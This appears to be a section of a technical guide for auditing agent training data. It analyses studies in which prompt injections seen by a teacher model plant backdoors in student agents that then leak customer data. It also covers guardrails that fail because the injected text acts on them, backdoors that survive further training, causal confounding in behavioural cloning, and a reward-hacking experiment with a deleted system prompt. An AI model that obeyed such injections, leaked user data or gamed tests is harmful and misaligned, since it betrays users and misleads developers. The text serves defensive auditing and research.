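Ordinary susceptibility to prompt injection explains only part of the students' behavior. The injected text was present during the tests, and many agents fall for prompt injections. Boisvert and colleagues raise this objection and answer it with the first row of the table, which shows that before training, the same text worked on the retail model in 17% of runs and on the web model in 41%. Training on the compromised runs added 83 and 51 percentage points, respectively.

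That answers the objection only if the poisoned samples caused the rise. The students also learned from thousands of ordinary samples, and that alone could have made them more obedient. Testing this would require training a student only on clean runs and showing it the injected text. The paper reports no such result. Its appendix includes students trained on clean retail runs but leaves their attack success rate blank, and an earlier version does the same for a student trained on clean web runs.

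*Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* (2025) found that training models on harmless agent tasks made them more likely to carry out harmful ones and less likely to refuse. Li and colleagues likewise found that purely benign samples can weaken the safety training of instruction-tuned models. Both results are about safety behaviour in general. Obeying a tool's reply is a somewhat different failing, but training could affect it in the same way.

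Competence is another possible cause. Before training, the Llama model completed 0.6% of its web tasks, so it could hardly operate a browser, and in some cases it may have tried to leak data and failed. Any training that taught it to write valid actions might have raised the attack success rate, even if the model became no more likely to attempt what the attack instructed.

If a retail student trained on clean runs had obeyed the text 60% of the time, the poisoned samples would account for 40 points of the 83-point rise from 17% to 100%, and ordinary training for the other 43. Ordinary training alone probably can't explain a rise that large, but the paper has no figure that would show how much it contributed. An auditor can cite the experiment as good evidence that students trained on such data obey the text far more often, but as weaker evidence of how much the 200 poisoned samples contributed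 to the increase.

It is also unclear what exactly the students learned. Boisvert and colleagues describe a poisoned observation as

$$o^{\dagger} = (o, t, j), \qquad \pi_E(o^{\dagger}) = a^{\dagger} \text{ with high probability},$$

where $o$ is the ordinary content, $t$ is the trigger, $j$ is the injected instruction, $\pi_E$ is the teacher's policy and $a^{\dagger}$ is the harmful action. This allows for an attacker who needs $j$ only while the teacher is collecting data. Once the student has learned to connect $t$ with $a^{\dagger}$, a harmless-looking $t$ would be enough to set it off. In the experiments, however, the injected text served as both $t$ and $j$, and it was there in full during the tests. The results therefore don't show that a student would leak after seeing the trigger without the instruction.

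They also don't show whether the students would obey an injection with different wording. An auditor would want to know this, because a student that had learned to obey instructions from tools in general would be open to every attacker, while one that had learned to respond only to a particular passage would be safe unless someone reused it.

### Screening the poisoned data

A developer could try to catch the poisoned samples before training. Boisvert and colleagues ran four guardrail models over both datasets. The detection rate is the share of poisoned samples a model caught, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless samples it flagged.

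| Guardrail model | Web: detected | Web: false alarms | Retail: detected | Retail: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| AprielGuard | 69.3% | 0.0% | 9.7% | 6.5% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 6.6% | 6.0% | 20.8% | 50.3% |

These results are poor, given that the poisoned samples contain an explicit, plain-text instruction to leak information. AprielGuard did well on the web data but caught fewer than one in ten poisoned samples in the retail data. GPT-OSS-Safeguard had the best detection rate on the retail data only because it flagged so much. Boisvert and colleagues found that the model flagged personal details wherever they appeared, such as an address or card number in a customer's own message, and missed the tool reply that contained the attack.

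They suggest that the other two failed almost completely because the injected text acts on the guardrail as well as on the agent. A guardrail model is also a language model that reads the sample, so an instruction inside the sample can influence it. As evidence, they point out that detection was even lower here than on directly poisoned data, which contained triggers but no such instruction. This is consistent with their explanation, but the two kinds of data differ in other ways too. A cleaner test would be to delete the instruction from the same samples and screen them again.

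In a separate test, the researchers asked GPT-5 models to judge the actions of backdoored agents as they worked. GPT-5 mini caught every malicious action on the web tasks with no false alarms, but on the τ-Bench tasks it caught none and flagged 89% of the harmless cases. The full GPT-5 caught only 29% on the web and 23% on τ-Bench. The smallest model, GPT-5 nano, caught 89% on the web and 88% on τ-Bench, but with a 59% false alarm rate on τ-Bench. The researchers attribute the difference between settings to context, because a call to an outside program is often legitimate and a malicious one can be recognized only from the user's request and the earlier steps. A screening tool that worked on one dataset may therefore be useless on the next, so an auditor should test it on known examples from the dataset being audited.

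### What remains after filtering

Partial screening helps only if it brings the number of poisoned samples below what the student needs to learn the behaviour. For the web data, AprielGuard's 69.3% detection rate would leave

$$1{,}242 \times (1 - 0.693) \approx 381$$

poisoned samples. The paper gives 372, which would correspond to a detection rate of 70%, so somebody probably rounded along the way. For the retail data, GPT-OSS-Safeguard would leave $200 \times (1 - 0.208) \approx 158$, as the paper has it.

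Boisvert and colleagues conclude that the attack would survive, because in both cases the screening leaves more poisoned samples than the smallest number that worked in their other experiments. On the web, 225 samples, or 0.5% of the dataset, were enough for what they call a nontrivial attack success rate. On τ-Bench, 100 samples produced a success rate of 97.1%.

The conclusion is plausible, but it is an inference, because nobody tested it directly by training a student on the filtered data. It relies on doses from direct poisoning with harmless-looking triggers. In the environment experiments, the trigger was an instruction that the untrained models already sometimes obeyed, so fewer samples might have been enough. Alternatively, the samples that got past AprielGuard might have been unusual and taught the behaviour less well. The paper also reports only one dose of environment poisoning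 for each setting.

In the direct experiments, the effective dose varied with the trigger and the size of the model. When 5% of the web data was poisoned, a readable trigger of about 100 tokens worked in 98.2% of tests, while a string of random-looking codes of the same length worked in 8.4%. Poisoning 25% of the data raised the random string's success rate only to 59%. The same 200 τ-Bench samples produced an attack success rate of 99.7% in a 7-billion-parameter model and 47% in a 3-billion-parameter model. An auditor therefore can't treat 100 or 225 as a safe limit for other data or another student model.

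The false alarms in the retail data change the calculation further. If GPT-OSS-Safeguard flags half of the 3,800 clean samples and the developer deletes them, about 1,900 clean samples remain alongside the 158 poisoned ones. The poisoned share would rise from 5% to 7.7%, and the developer would lose half the useful data.

But the researchers arrived at the figure of 158 by crediting a guardrail with a detection only if it flagged the turn that held the injected text. A developer who deletes a whole sample for any flag would also remove the poisoned samples that the guardrail flagged for the wrong reason. If the guardrail flags poisoned samples at least as often as clean ones, at most about 100 of the 200 would survive, roughly the dose that worked in the direct experiments. Anyone who reports a detection rate for a dataset should say whether it applies to single turns or whole samples, because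 the two can lead to opposite decisions.

### Further training and larger models

Developers often continue training a student after it has learned from recorded runs, which might remove an unwanted behaviour. Boisvert and colleagues tested this with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task several times, and attempt $i$ with reward $r_i$ gets the score

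$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r)}{\operatorname{std}(r)},$$

where the mean and standard deviation are over the attempts at that task. Training makes the actions in attempts with a positive score more likely and those in attempts with a negative score less likely. In this case, the reward was 1 if the agent completed the task and 0 if it didn't.

They trained on 200 clean retail tasks for three epochs (passes through the tasks). Task success rose from 35.4% to 44.6% after the first epoch and was 45.3% at the end. Attack success started at 99.7% and ended at 99.6%. The starting model's figures match those of the directly poisoned student, not the environment-poisoned one, so the result is evidence about how long such behaviour lasts once a model has it, regardless of how the model acquired it.

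The result is unsurprising because the formula gives an agent that completes the exchange and leaks the address the same reward as one that only completes the exchange. The trigger also never appeared in the 200 tasks, so the model had no occasion to leak during training. To discourage the leak, the reward would have to depend on what the agent did along the way, and the tasks would have to include the trigger.

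Supervised training on clean data didn't remove the behaviour either. The researchers took heavily poisoned models, with the backdoor in up to half of their training samples, and trained them on thousands of clean ones. The attack success rate stayed above 90% on τ-Bench and near 100% on web tasks. A detection method called Watch the Weights, which looks for unusual internal activity in a fine-tuned model, recognised every attack in these models. But it also flagged 97% of the harmless τ-Bench tasks and all of the harmless web tasks, so an alarm was almost no evidence of an attack.

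Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* that a backdoor can survive an even longer sequence of training stages. They poisoned 0.1% of a 4-billion-parameter model's pretraining text, then put the model through clean supervised, preference and reinforcement training. With a trigger that looks like ordinary text, the finished agent issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts. This measure is looser than a single-run rate, because a chance of about 8% per attempt would produce the same figure if every prompt were equally susceptible. They did test unpoisoned models as a control, and those never issued the command.

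Boisvert and colleagues' test of model size also matches the directly poisoned students. At a 5% dose, attack success was 47.0% for a model with 3 billion parameters and 99.7% for models with 7, 14 and 32 billion. Task success rose from 33.0% to 52.3% over the same range, so a developer who chose a larger student in this model family got a more capable agent that was no safer.

Larger students were also more likely to show the behaviour on tasks unlike their training data. The researchers trained models on directly poisoned retail data, then tested them on τ-Bench's airline tasks. At the 5% dose, the backdoor worked in 1% of airline tests for the 3-billion-parameter model and 82% for the 7-billion-parameter one. A student can therefore misbehave in a domain its training data didn't cover, and an auditor who tests it only on tasks like those in the records may miss this.

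The choice of which checkpoint (a saved copy from partway through training) to keep can also affect how often a student leaks. In one early direct-poisoning run, a web student trained on 50% poisoned data leaked in only 39.8% of tests, far less often than students trained on smaller shares of poisoned data. The researchers had kept the checkpoint with the best task success, as a developer would, but other checkpoints from the same run leaked in every test.

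One experiment replaced the leak with a goal that conflicted with the user's task. The attacker wanted the triggered agent to leave for another website. With 5% poisoned web data, a Qwen student did so in 69% of tests but completed only 5% of its tasks, a failure rate that a developer would notice. The paper does not state whether this student was poisoned directly or through its environment, though its model and share of poisoned data differ from those of the web student poisoned through its environment. The leak in the main experiments was hard to notice because it did the user no visible harm, so an auditor should pay particular attention to extra actions that don't interfere with the task.

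### How far the result carries

The students in the environment experiments had 7 and 8 billion parameters, and the retail teacher dates from 2024. A newer teacher might obey injected text less often, which would reduce the number of poisoned samples. Other students might also respond differently. Li and colleagues retested several attacks on fine-tuned models and found that success depended heavily on the model and did not rise steadily with size. Poisoned fine-tuning can also affect large commercial models. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) cites an experiment in which 2% poisoned data cut GPT-4o's refusal rate from 94% to 4%, although that attack targeted refusals and involved no misled teacher.

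The attack was fairly easy to carry out in these experiments. The teacher encountered the injected text often enough to produce hundreds of samples, and the student saw the identical text while doing its tasks. On the open web, an attacker would need to guess which pages a teacher will visit and later get the same text in front of a deployed student. This would be far easier for a company whose tool both the teacher and the student use than for a seller with a single product page.

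Searches by title and topic returned no independent replication. *Silent Sabotage*, an earlier paper from ServiceNow Research, reports that modifying 5% of collected traces was enough to plant a backdoor, but it is not independent, because the two papers share a lead author and most of this paper's authors work at ServiceNow Research. Boisvert and colleagues ran all their experiments in synthetic environments, without live systems or real users' data. They showed that the attack can work but did not estimate how many existing datasets contain runs like these.

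## Draw the causes of each action, including those missing from the record

In Boisvert and colleagues' datasets, each leak was in the same record as the text that caused it. An auditor can't assume this will always be true, because collection software may crop screenshots, shorten long pages or remove advertisements before saving the record, and some of what a teacher reads may never be logged. The student then learns from an action without the text that prompted it. A small causal graph is enough to work out what it learns.

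### The graph of one step

The graph has four quantities. $E$ is what the environment's controller did, such as putting up a banner. $O$ is the observation as the dataset stores it. $U$ is everything else the teacher saw or was told at that step, such as a cropped part of the page, the developer's standing instructions or a note retrieved from memory. $A$ is the recorded action. The arrows are

$$E \to O, \qquad E \to U, \qquad O \to A, \qquad U \to A.$$

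The graph has no direct arrow from $E$ to $A$ because a shop can normally influence an agent's choice only through what the agent receives. In a longer run, the graph repeats at every step, with an added arrow from each action to the next observation.

To fill in the graph for a real dataset, an auditor can compare the training file with the exact input that the collection software sent to the teacher at one step. Anything in the input but not in the file belongs to $U$. If nobody kept the raw inputs, the auditor can read the collection code and note each place where it cuts or replaces text. The list of who controlled what then shows which parts of $O$ and $U$ need an arrow from $E$.

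### What cloning estimates

The ideal cloned student matches the teacher's action frequencies, $P(a \mid o)$. Splitting these up by what the controller did and what the teacher saw off the record gives

$$P(a \mid o) = \sum_{e,u} P(a \mid o, u, e)\,P(e, u \mid o) = \sum_{e,u} P(a \mid o, u)\,P(e, u \mid o).$$

The second step drops $e$ from the first factor because $E$ has no direct arrow to $A$. This leaves the teacher's response to everything it saw, averaged over the hidden circumstances. The weights are the frequencies during collection, and the student keeps them even if it later works in a very different environment.

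Suppose a dataset holds 10,000 product pages, and the shop put a banner for a £5 descaling kit on a random 1,000 of them. No user asked for the kit. The teacher bought it on 800 (80%) of the pages with the banner and on 450 (5%) of the 9,000 pages without it.

### When the record contains the cause

If the file keeps the banner, then $o$ includes it, $U$ contains nothing that matters, and the average has only one term. The student learns to buy the kit on 80% of pages with the banner and 5% of pages without it. This estimate is unconfounded, and the student has copied the teacher correctly. The copied behaviour is itself faulty, so more data of the same kind would only make the copy more exact.

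The student may still respond to something other than the banner. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) shows that a cloned model can predict an action from any feature that accompanies it. In its example, a model learns to drive from images that include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The model can learn to brake when the light is on. It then predicts the recorded braking well but fails on the road, because the light stays off until the model itself brakes. A model trained on the same images with the dashboard covered attends to pedestrians instead.

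The experiments tested this on MountainCar and Hopper, two simulated control tasks, and on three Atari games. Each task had two versions, and only one showed the student the teacher's previous action, for example as a small number in the corner of the game screen. All the students predicted the teacher's actions with almost no error on demonstrations held back from training. But the students that saw the previous action either needed many more demonstrations to perform the task as well as the others or never did. In Pong, they played worse than the other students even though they predicted the held-back demonstrations better.

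De Haan and colleagues also reprint results from a driving simulator based on a video game. A model given the car's recent path had a lower prediction error than one without it (0.834 against 0.989), but it drove about half as far, needed 2.9 interventions instead of 1.3 and had 6.5 collisions instead of 3.4. The collision figures have wide error margins.

In the kit data, the shop's campaign might also have changed the colour of the buy button. A student that responds to the colour would reach the same 80% and 5% on the recorded pages. An auditor who tests it on a page with the banner and the old button could wrongly conclude that the student is safe. A low error on held-out records doesn't rule this out, since the banner and the new colour appear together there too.

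To find the true causes, de Haan and colleagues trained one network to act on any of the $2^n$ subsets of $n$ observed features, by hiding features at random during training. Each subset gives a different policy. They then either ran these policies and kept the features associated with high rewards, or asked the expert what to do in the situations where the policies' actions differed most. Running the policies identified the true causes within tens of episodes on MountainCar and Hopper. It also worked in the Atari games, but asking the expert did not.

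The method needs observations that can be split into separate features. Scrambling MountainCar's features together lowered the reward after 20 expert queries from −140 to −165. A web page has no predefined list of features, so an auditor has to choose which parts to hide.

### When the record lacks the cause

Now suppose that the developer's cleaning software strips the banner from the saved pages but keeps the actions. The banner moves from $O$ to $U$, where it is a hidden confounder, and the student learns the average:

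$$P(\text{buy} \mid o) = 0.10 \times 0.80 + 0.90 \times 0.05 = 0.125.$$

On pages that never had a banner, the student buys the kit two and a half times as often as the teacher did. Without any banners, the teacher would have bought about 500 kits instead of 1,250, so the banner caused about 750 of the purchases. By deleting the banner, the developer spread those purchases over all 10,000 pages.

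A student trained on the stripped file also gets no practice with banners, so its response to one in deployment will depend on its earlier training. Boisvert and colleagues' models sometimes obeyed injected text even before they were trained on any poisoned runs, so a developer can't assume that the student will ignore the banner.

An auditor who has only the stripped file can't recover what happened. The same file could come from a shop with no banner, where the teacher buys the kit at random on 12.5% of pages. If each page comes from a separate run, the auditor couldn't tell the two shops apart from their files, however many pages they contain. Yet taking down the banner in the first shop would cut purchases to 5%, while the second has no banner to remove. To distinguish them, the auditor would need the raw logs or a new collection with the banner removed.

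### When a copy can still match the teacher

A missing cause doesn't always make the student's results worse than the teacher's. Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2020), in *Causal Imitation Learning With Unobserved Confounders*, found the exact condition. They add an unrecorded outcome $Y$ that the action affects, such as whether the customer is better off. The teacher's results are imitable if the recorded data determine a policy $\pi$ for which

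$$P(y \mid do(\pi)) = P(y)$$

in every model of the world that fits the causal graph. The notation $do(\pi)$ means putting the student's policy in the teacher's place and leaving everything else alone.

Under their condition, imitation is possible if and only if some set $Z$ of recorded quantities, all of which the student can use when it acts, makes $A$ and $Y$ independent given $Z$ after every arrow leaving $A$ is deleted. The student then follows the policy $P(a \mid z)$, which is ordinary cloning on $Z$. To check independence, the auditor checks that each remaining path between $A$ and $Y$ is blocked. A path is blocked if $Z$ includes a quantity on it where two of the path's arrows do not meet. It is also blocked if two of its arrows meet at a quantity and $Z$ contains neither that quantity nor anything it affects.

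Whether the stripped banner satisfies this depends on whether it was related to the outcome. If it was only a nudge, customers are better off without the kit, with or without the banner. Every path from $A$ back to $Y$ then runs through $O$, so $Z = \{O\}$ works. The teacher and a student that buys the kit on 12.5% of pages both leave 87.5% of purchases free of an unwanted kit.

If the banner announced a real discount, and the kit is worth buying only at that price, nothing in the record can block the path $A \leftarrow U \to Y$. The teacher makes the right choice on $0.1 \times 0.80 + 0.9 \times 0.95 = 93.5\%$ of pages, and the cloned student on $0.1 \times 0.125 + 0.9 \times 0.875 = 80\%$. The best policy for a student that can't see the banner is never to buy the kit, which is right on 90% of pages, still fewer than the teacher.

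Zhang and colleagues illustrate the same difference with drone footage of drivers on a highway. The footage shows the cars' speeds and positions but not the tail light of the car in front, which the driver also reacts to. In their numerical version, the driver always earns a reward of 1. The driver's choices look random from the footage alone, so a clone picks each action with equal probability and earns 0.5 on average. If the tail light has no effect on the reward, a clone can match the driver's reward.

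The case that meets the imitability condition is the nudge, the attack an auditor worries about. Imitability only ensures that the student gets the teacher's results, including the unwanted kits, and only if the environment stays as it was during collection. In a shop without banners, 95% of the teacher's purchases would be free of the kit, while the student's rate would stay at 87.5%.

A hidden cause also harms imitation less if the student can reconstruct it from the record. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2022) gives the example of a driver who reacts to car horns, which the dataset doesn't include. The horns depend only on the cars in front, behind and to the side. A student with cameras in all three directions can match the driver perfectly, but without the side camera it scores 0.5 instead of 1.

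Reconstruction is harmful when the removed cause was an attack. Suppose the cleaning software removes the banner but leaves a campaign code in the web address, and the code appears on 90% of the banner pages and 10% of the others. Half of the pages with the code had a banner, so the student learns to buy the kit on 42.5% of them, compared with about 5.9% of pages without the code. The code is now a weaker trigger than the banner was, and an auditor who searches the file for suspicious text would probably miss it.

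### Runs with many actions

For runs with several actions $A_1, \ldots, A_n$, Kumor and colleagues choose a set $Z_i$ of quantities recorded before each action $A_i$. To check $A_i$, they redraw the graph as if the student were already taking every later action $A_j$, replacing the arrows into $A_j$ with arrows from $Z_j$. The check succeeds if $A_i$ and $Y$ are independent given $Z_i$ once the arrows leaving $A_i$ are deleted, or if $A_i$ no longer affects $Y$ in the redrawn graph. Imitation is possible if and only if some choice of sets succeeds for every action.

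A later action can override an earlier one and remove its effect on the outcome. Suppose a hidden banner influences the student to add a kit to the basket. If the student then rebuilds the basket at checkout from the user's request alone, the order won't include the kit. An auditor who finds an unexplained action should check whether anything later in the run undoes it.

Errors can also build up without a simpler check catching them. Kumor and colleagues construct a two-step task in which the demonstrator's first action copies a hidden coin toss. The second action copies a recorded value that combines this toss with another hidden one. Together the two actions cancel out both tosses, and the demonstrator always earns 1. A student that can't see the first toss breaks the cancellation at the first step and can't repair it at the second, so it earns 0.5. The task still satisfies the standard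 condition for estimating the effect of a sequence of actions.

### Causes that the teacher never saw

The teacher saw the banner, so its reasoning might mention it, and running the teacher again on the original page could reveal the effect. Other causes are hidden from the teacher as well as missing from the record. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) distinguishes the two kinds of cause with an example from airline pricing. Experts set a profit margin using their knowledge of seasons and events, which the dataset lacks. The recorded price also depends on fluctuating operating costs, which the experts don't know when they set the margin.

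They write the recorded action as $a_t = f(s_t, u_t) + \varepsilon_t$. Here $f$ is what the expert intends, $s_t$ is the recorded state, $u_t$ is what only the expert sees, and $\varepsilon_t$ is a disturbance that neither the expert nor the student sees. If $h_t$ is the recorded history, cloning estimates

$$\mathbb{E}[a_t \mid h_t] = \mathbb{E}[f(s_t, u_t) \mid h_t] + \mathbb{E}[\varepsilon_t \mid h_t].$$

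The first term is the best guess at the expert's intention given the history. The second is an error, which is nonzero because the disturbance also affects the recorded states. The student learns this error as though the expert had intended it.

Something similar could happen to a web agent if a script on the page swaps two buttons just as the teacher clicks, so that a click meant for "No thanks" lands on "Add kit". If the logger stores the button that received the click, the graph needs an arrow directly from $E$ to $A$, and the teacher's reasoning will contain no trace of the cause. An auditor can detect the swap only if the log includes both the action the teacher issued and its effect.

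Shao and colleagues can remove the error under two assumptions. The disturbance must simply add to the action, and disturbances $k$ steps apart must be independent. The history up to $k$ steps ago is then unrelated to the present disturbance but still helps to predict the present state. The student's policy $\pi$ therefore has to satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}[a_t - \pi(h_t) \mid h_{t-k}] = 0.$$

Statisticians call a quantity used this way an instrument. The assumptions suit prices and steering angles better than a web agent's actions. Nobody can add a disturbance to a click on one of thirty links, and a shop's script may run on every page, so that its influence doesn't fade after $k$ steps. Shao and colleagues note that recovering the expert's policy from the recordings is generally impossible without further assumptions.

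### A student that learns from its own purchases

A student usually sees its earlier actions as part of its input, and a hidden cause can make it misread them. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) explain the problem in *Shaking the foundations* with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on the expert's runs without knowing where the prize is learns that whichever box gets opened contains the prize. When the model has to choose, it picks a box at random and then predicts with certainty that it will find the prize.

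When the model watches the expert, it can soundly infer where the prize is from the expert's choice, because that choice depended on the prize's location. The model's own choice didn't depend on the location, so Ortega and colleagues treat it as an intervention, which leaves the probability of the prize being in each box at one half.

The stripped banner has the same effect if it stayed up for whole runs. Say it was up in 10% of runs, and the rest of the page gives no clue to it. Before the teacher has done anything, a purchase on the next page has a probability of 12.5%. After one purchase, the chance that the run had a banner rises to $0.08 / 0.125 = 64\%$, and the probability of another purchase is

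$$0.64 \times 0.80 + 0.36 \times 0.05 = 0.53.$$

A student that predicts the teacher accurately must learn this pattern. If it then buys one kit by chance in a shop with no banners, its own purchase becomes evidence of a banner, and the probability that it buys again on the next page is 53%, rising to 77% after two purchases. About one in ten long runs would come to look as if a banner were up throughout.

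The pattern also gives an auditor a clue that isn't visible in the 12.5% average. The teacher would buy a kit on both of two pages in 1.6% of cases if there were no hidden cause, but it does so in 6.6% with the hidden banner. Purchases that cluster within runs therefore suggest that something is missing from the record. The auditor can't tell what is missing from the clusters alone, because a group of users who wanted the kit would produce the same ones.

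Ortega and colleagues show the effect in a small simulation with five slot machines. The best machine pays out 75% of the time and each of the others 25%. An expert who knows which machine is best plays it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. An imitator that didn't know which was best played three runs of 20 rounds with each of two methods. It settled on a wrong machine in two of the three runs when it treated its own past choices as evidence, but found the best machine in all three when it treated them as interventions. With so few runs, the simulation illustrates the mathematics more than it measures the effect.

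They propose letting the student act and having the expert say, at each step, what the expert would have done. This requires an expert who is still available and knows the hidden cause. A fixed set of recordings isn't enough, even if it contains every possible sequence of events, because when the student departs from one recording, another recording that matches its action may come from a run with a different hidden cause. They add that the problem is negligible when the observations already reveal the hidden cause, so keeping the banner in the file would prevent it.

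### An experiment with a deleted prompt

The numbers in the examples so far follow from the assumptions. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (ariana_azarbal, vgillioz and TurnTrout, LessWrong, 2025) describes an experiment that deleted a real cause from a model's training data. Reward hacking means scoring well on a test without doing the task properly. The tasks were programming problems with several test cases, one of them wrong, so a program could pass them all only by treating the wrong case specially.

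They had GPT-4o-mini write answers under a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) that encouraged it to pass the tests even by cheating. It cheated in 28% of answers. To find honest answers, they sampled ten per problem, used a language model to remove any remaining cheating, and then removed by hand two or three cheating answers the model had missed. This left 146 honest answers. They then deleted the system prompt from the data and trained GPT-4o-mini on the rest.

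On new problems of the same kind, the trained model cheated clearly more often than before, though every answer it had learned from was honest. A model trained on honest answers with the prompt left in cheated less often. Training on honest answers without the prompt produced almost as much cheating as training only on cheating answers with the prompt left in. This comparison makes the effect look somewhat larger than it is, because a model that learns to cheat when told to won't necessarily cheat when it isn't told to.

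In the graph, the system prompt is $U$, the programming problem is $O$, and the model's reasoning and answer are $A$. The prompt was present every time, so the student learned to respond to the problem alone the way the teacher had responded to the problem with the encouragement. The filter removed only the effects of the prompt that showed in the final answer.

By the researchers' count, half of the reasoning texts mentioned the test cases, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% pointed out that one was wrong. An auditor who read the reasoning could therefore have found traces of the prompt, which weakens the experiment as evidence about hidden causes. Training on the answers without the reasoning would show whether honest programs alone can carry the influence. The researchers agreed that this test would be valuable but did not report running it.

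They tested whether the effect depends on the teacher and student being the same model by training other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's answers. GPT-4o cheated more than before training, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had already cheated a lot, cheated less. But all of them cheated more than they did after training on honest answers with the prompt left in. A quirk shared only by copies of one model therefore can't explain the whole effect, though it may have added to GPT-4o-mini's rise, which was the largest.

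The dataset was small, and ariana_azarbal and colleagues confirmed the effect only on this task and a multiple-choice version of it. They don't think it explains why leading models cheat. The effect still matters for an audit because a developer can remove every bad final action, delete the text that encouraged those actions, and still end up with a worse student. An auditor should therefore ask for the full system prompt used during collection and compare it with the one in the training file.

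### What to do with the banner pages

A developer who still has the original kit data can keep the banner, remove it, replace the actions that followed it, or drop the runs that contain it. The table gives the share of pages on which the student learns to buy the kit.

| Treatment | Pages with the banner | Pages without it |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the banner and the action | 80% | 5% |
| Strip the banner, keep the action | No examples | 12.5% |
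| Keep the banner, replace the action | 5% | 5% |
| Drop every run with a banner | No examples | 5% |

Keeping the banner preserves a faithful record, and the student behaves normally wherever the banner is absent. An auditor can also count purchases with and without it. But anyone can then influence the student by putting up the same banner. The developer should keep the version with the banner as evidence, whichever version they use for training.

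Stripping the text takes little work and seems to remove the attack. It works if the text had no effect on the teacher. For a cookie notice that the teacher ignored, the rates with and without it are both 5%, and so is the average. But someone has to compare the two rates before deleting the notice, because the comparison is impossible afterwards. If the text did affect the teacher, stripping is the only one of the four treatments that makes the student worse on ordinary pages.

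Replacing the action is the only treatment that teaches the student to resist the banner. The 5% in the table assumes that each new action is what the teacher would have done on the same page without the banner. The developer can get these actions by showing the teacher the page with the banner removed, a kind of intervention that a later section describes. If annotators write "don't buy" every time instead, the student learns to buy 0% of the time on those pages and may refuse to buy the kit for a user who asks for it.

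The teacher's reasoning has to change along with the action. Otherwise the student trains on reasoning that supports buying the kit but ends by declining it, which resembles the honest answers in the reward-hacking experiment. The rest of the run no longer fits, because the next recorded page shows the kit in the basket. The developer can end the run at the corrected step or let the teacher continue from there. The corrected record is no longer faithful, so the developer should mark it as edited in the file.

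Dropping the runs requires no judgment about the right action and leaves no unexplained purchases behind, but it can discard much of the data. If each run covers ten pages and each page independently has a 10% chance of showing the banner, $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or about 65%, of the runs contain at least one. Dropping runs also depends on finding the banners. If the search misses half of the affected pages, the teacher still bought the kit on 80% of those that remain, so the student sees fewer examples of the behaviour but gains no examples against it. Selecting runs by what happened in them can also distort the dataset.

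## Account for the trajectories that were thrown away

A developer who drops every run with a banner is choosing which runs the student learns from. Most pipelines also filter runs, keeping only those that succeeded or that a judge scored highly. Anyone who can influence which runs succeed can therefore influence the dataset without writing any of its text.

*OffSeeker* (2026), which trains agents to research questions on the live web, uses a typical filter. It removes runs with invalid tool results, malformed steps, wrong answers or poor ratings from a language model, leaving about 33,000. Because the filter discards runs with failed tool calls, a tool maker could remove a run from the dataset just by making the tool return an error. *RSI-Prime* (2026), whose agents train other models, uses a stricter filter. It keeps a run only if the run passes four judges and the model it produces closes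 more than half of the gap between a base model and its instruction-tuned version.

### A shop that only affects which runs succeed

Suppose a teacher model shops for kettles 10,000 times. In 7,000 runs it compares offers from several sellers, and in 3,000 it buys the first offer listed. The shop's comparison page loads 40% of the time, and the runs that compare offers succeed only when it loads. Runs that buy the first offer succeed 90% of the time. The developer keeps only the successful runs, so the dataset contains 2,800 runs that compared offers and 2,700 that bought the first one. The teacher bought the first offer in 30% of its runs, but 49% of the student model's training examples show that behavior.

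Every record is faithful, and no page contains an instruction or a false statement. The success check also worked, since the agent did buy a suitable kettle in every kept run. The dataset would be the same whether the shop broke the page deliberately or just never repaired it.

The filter multiplies the odds of buying the first offer ($b$) instead of comparing ($c$) by the ratio of the two success rates. If $S=1$ means that the developer kept the run,

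$$\frac{P(b \mid S=1)}{P(c \mid S=1)} = \frac{P(b)}{P(c)} \times \frac{P(S=1 \mid b)}{P(S=1 \mid c)} = \frac{0.3}{0.7} \times \frac{0.9}{0.4} \approx 0.96.$$

The multiplier is the ratio of the two success rates, $0.9/0.4 = 2.25$, so rates of 9% and 4% would give the same multiplier. Attempting each task several times and keeping one success doesn't help, because there is still a 49% chance that the agent bought the first offer in the run that was kept.

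If each student copies its data perfectly and then becomes the next teacher, the odds grow by 2.25 every round.

| Model | Buys the first offer | Completes the task in this shop |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 30% | 55% |
| First student | 49% | 65% |
| Second student | 68% | 74% |
| Third student | 83% | 81% |

The developer sees the success rate climb and sees no reason to stop. The students in this shop really are getting better at buying kettles, but they are also giving up the comparison that might have saved the customer money, and the success check doesn't measure that loss.

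Selection can only amplify what the teacher already does. An action that the teacher takes in 1% of runs would need six rounds at the same ratio to pass 50%, and an action it never takes stays absent. An outsider could get around this limit by adding an instruction. Suppose a page tells agents to send it the customer's details, and the teacher obeys in 10% of runs. If the site lets 90% of the obedient runs finish but only 20% of the others, obedient runs make up a third of the kept data. The filter would more than triple the share of leaks, whereas Boisvert and colleagues' success filter only failed to remove them.

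### Retention in the causal graph

Hünermund and Bareinboim (2019), in *Causal Inference and Data Fusion in Econometrics*, explain how to draw this kind of selection. The analyst adds the retention variable $S$ to the graph, with an arrow to it from everything that affects whether a case enters the data. $S$ has no outgoing arrows. In the kettle runs, the teacher's choice $A$ and the state of the comparison page $E$ both affect the result $R$, which determines retention:

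$$A \to R \leftarrow E, \qquad R \to S.$$

If the teacher chooses its route without regard to the state of the page, $A$ and $E$ are independent across all 10,000 runs, because the two arrows meeting at $R$ block the path between them. Looking only at kept runs fixes $S$ at 1. Since $R$ affects $S$, this opens the path and makes $A$ and $E$ dependent.

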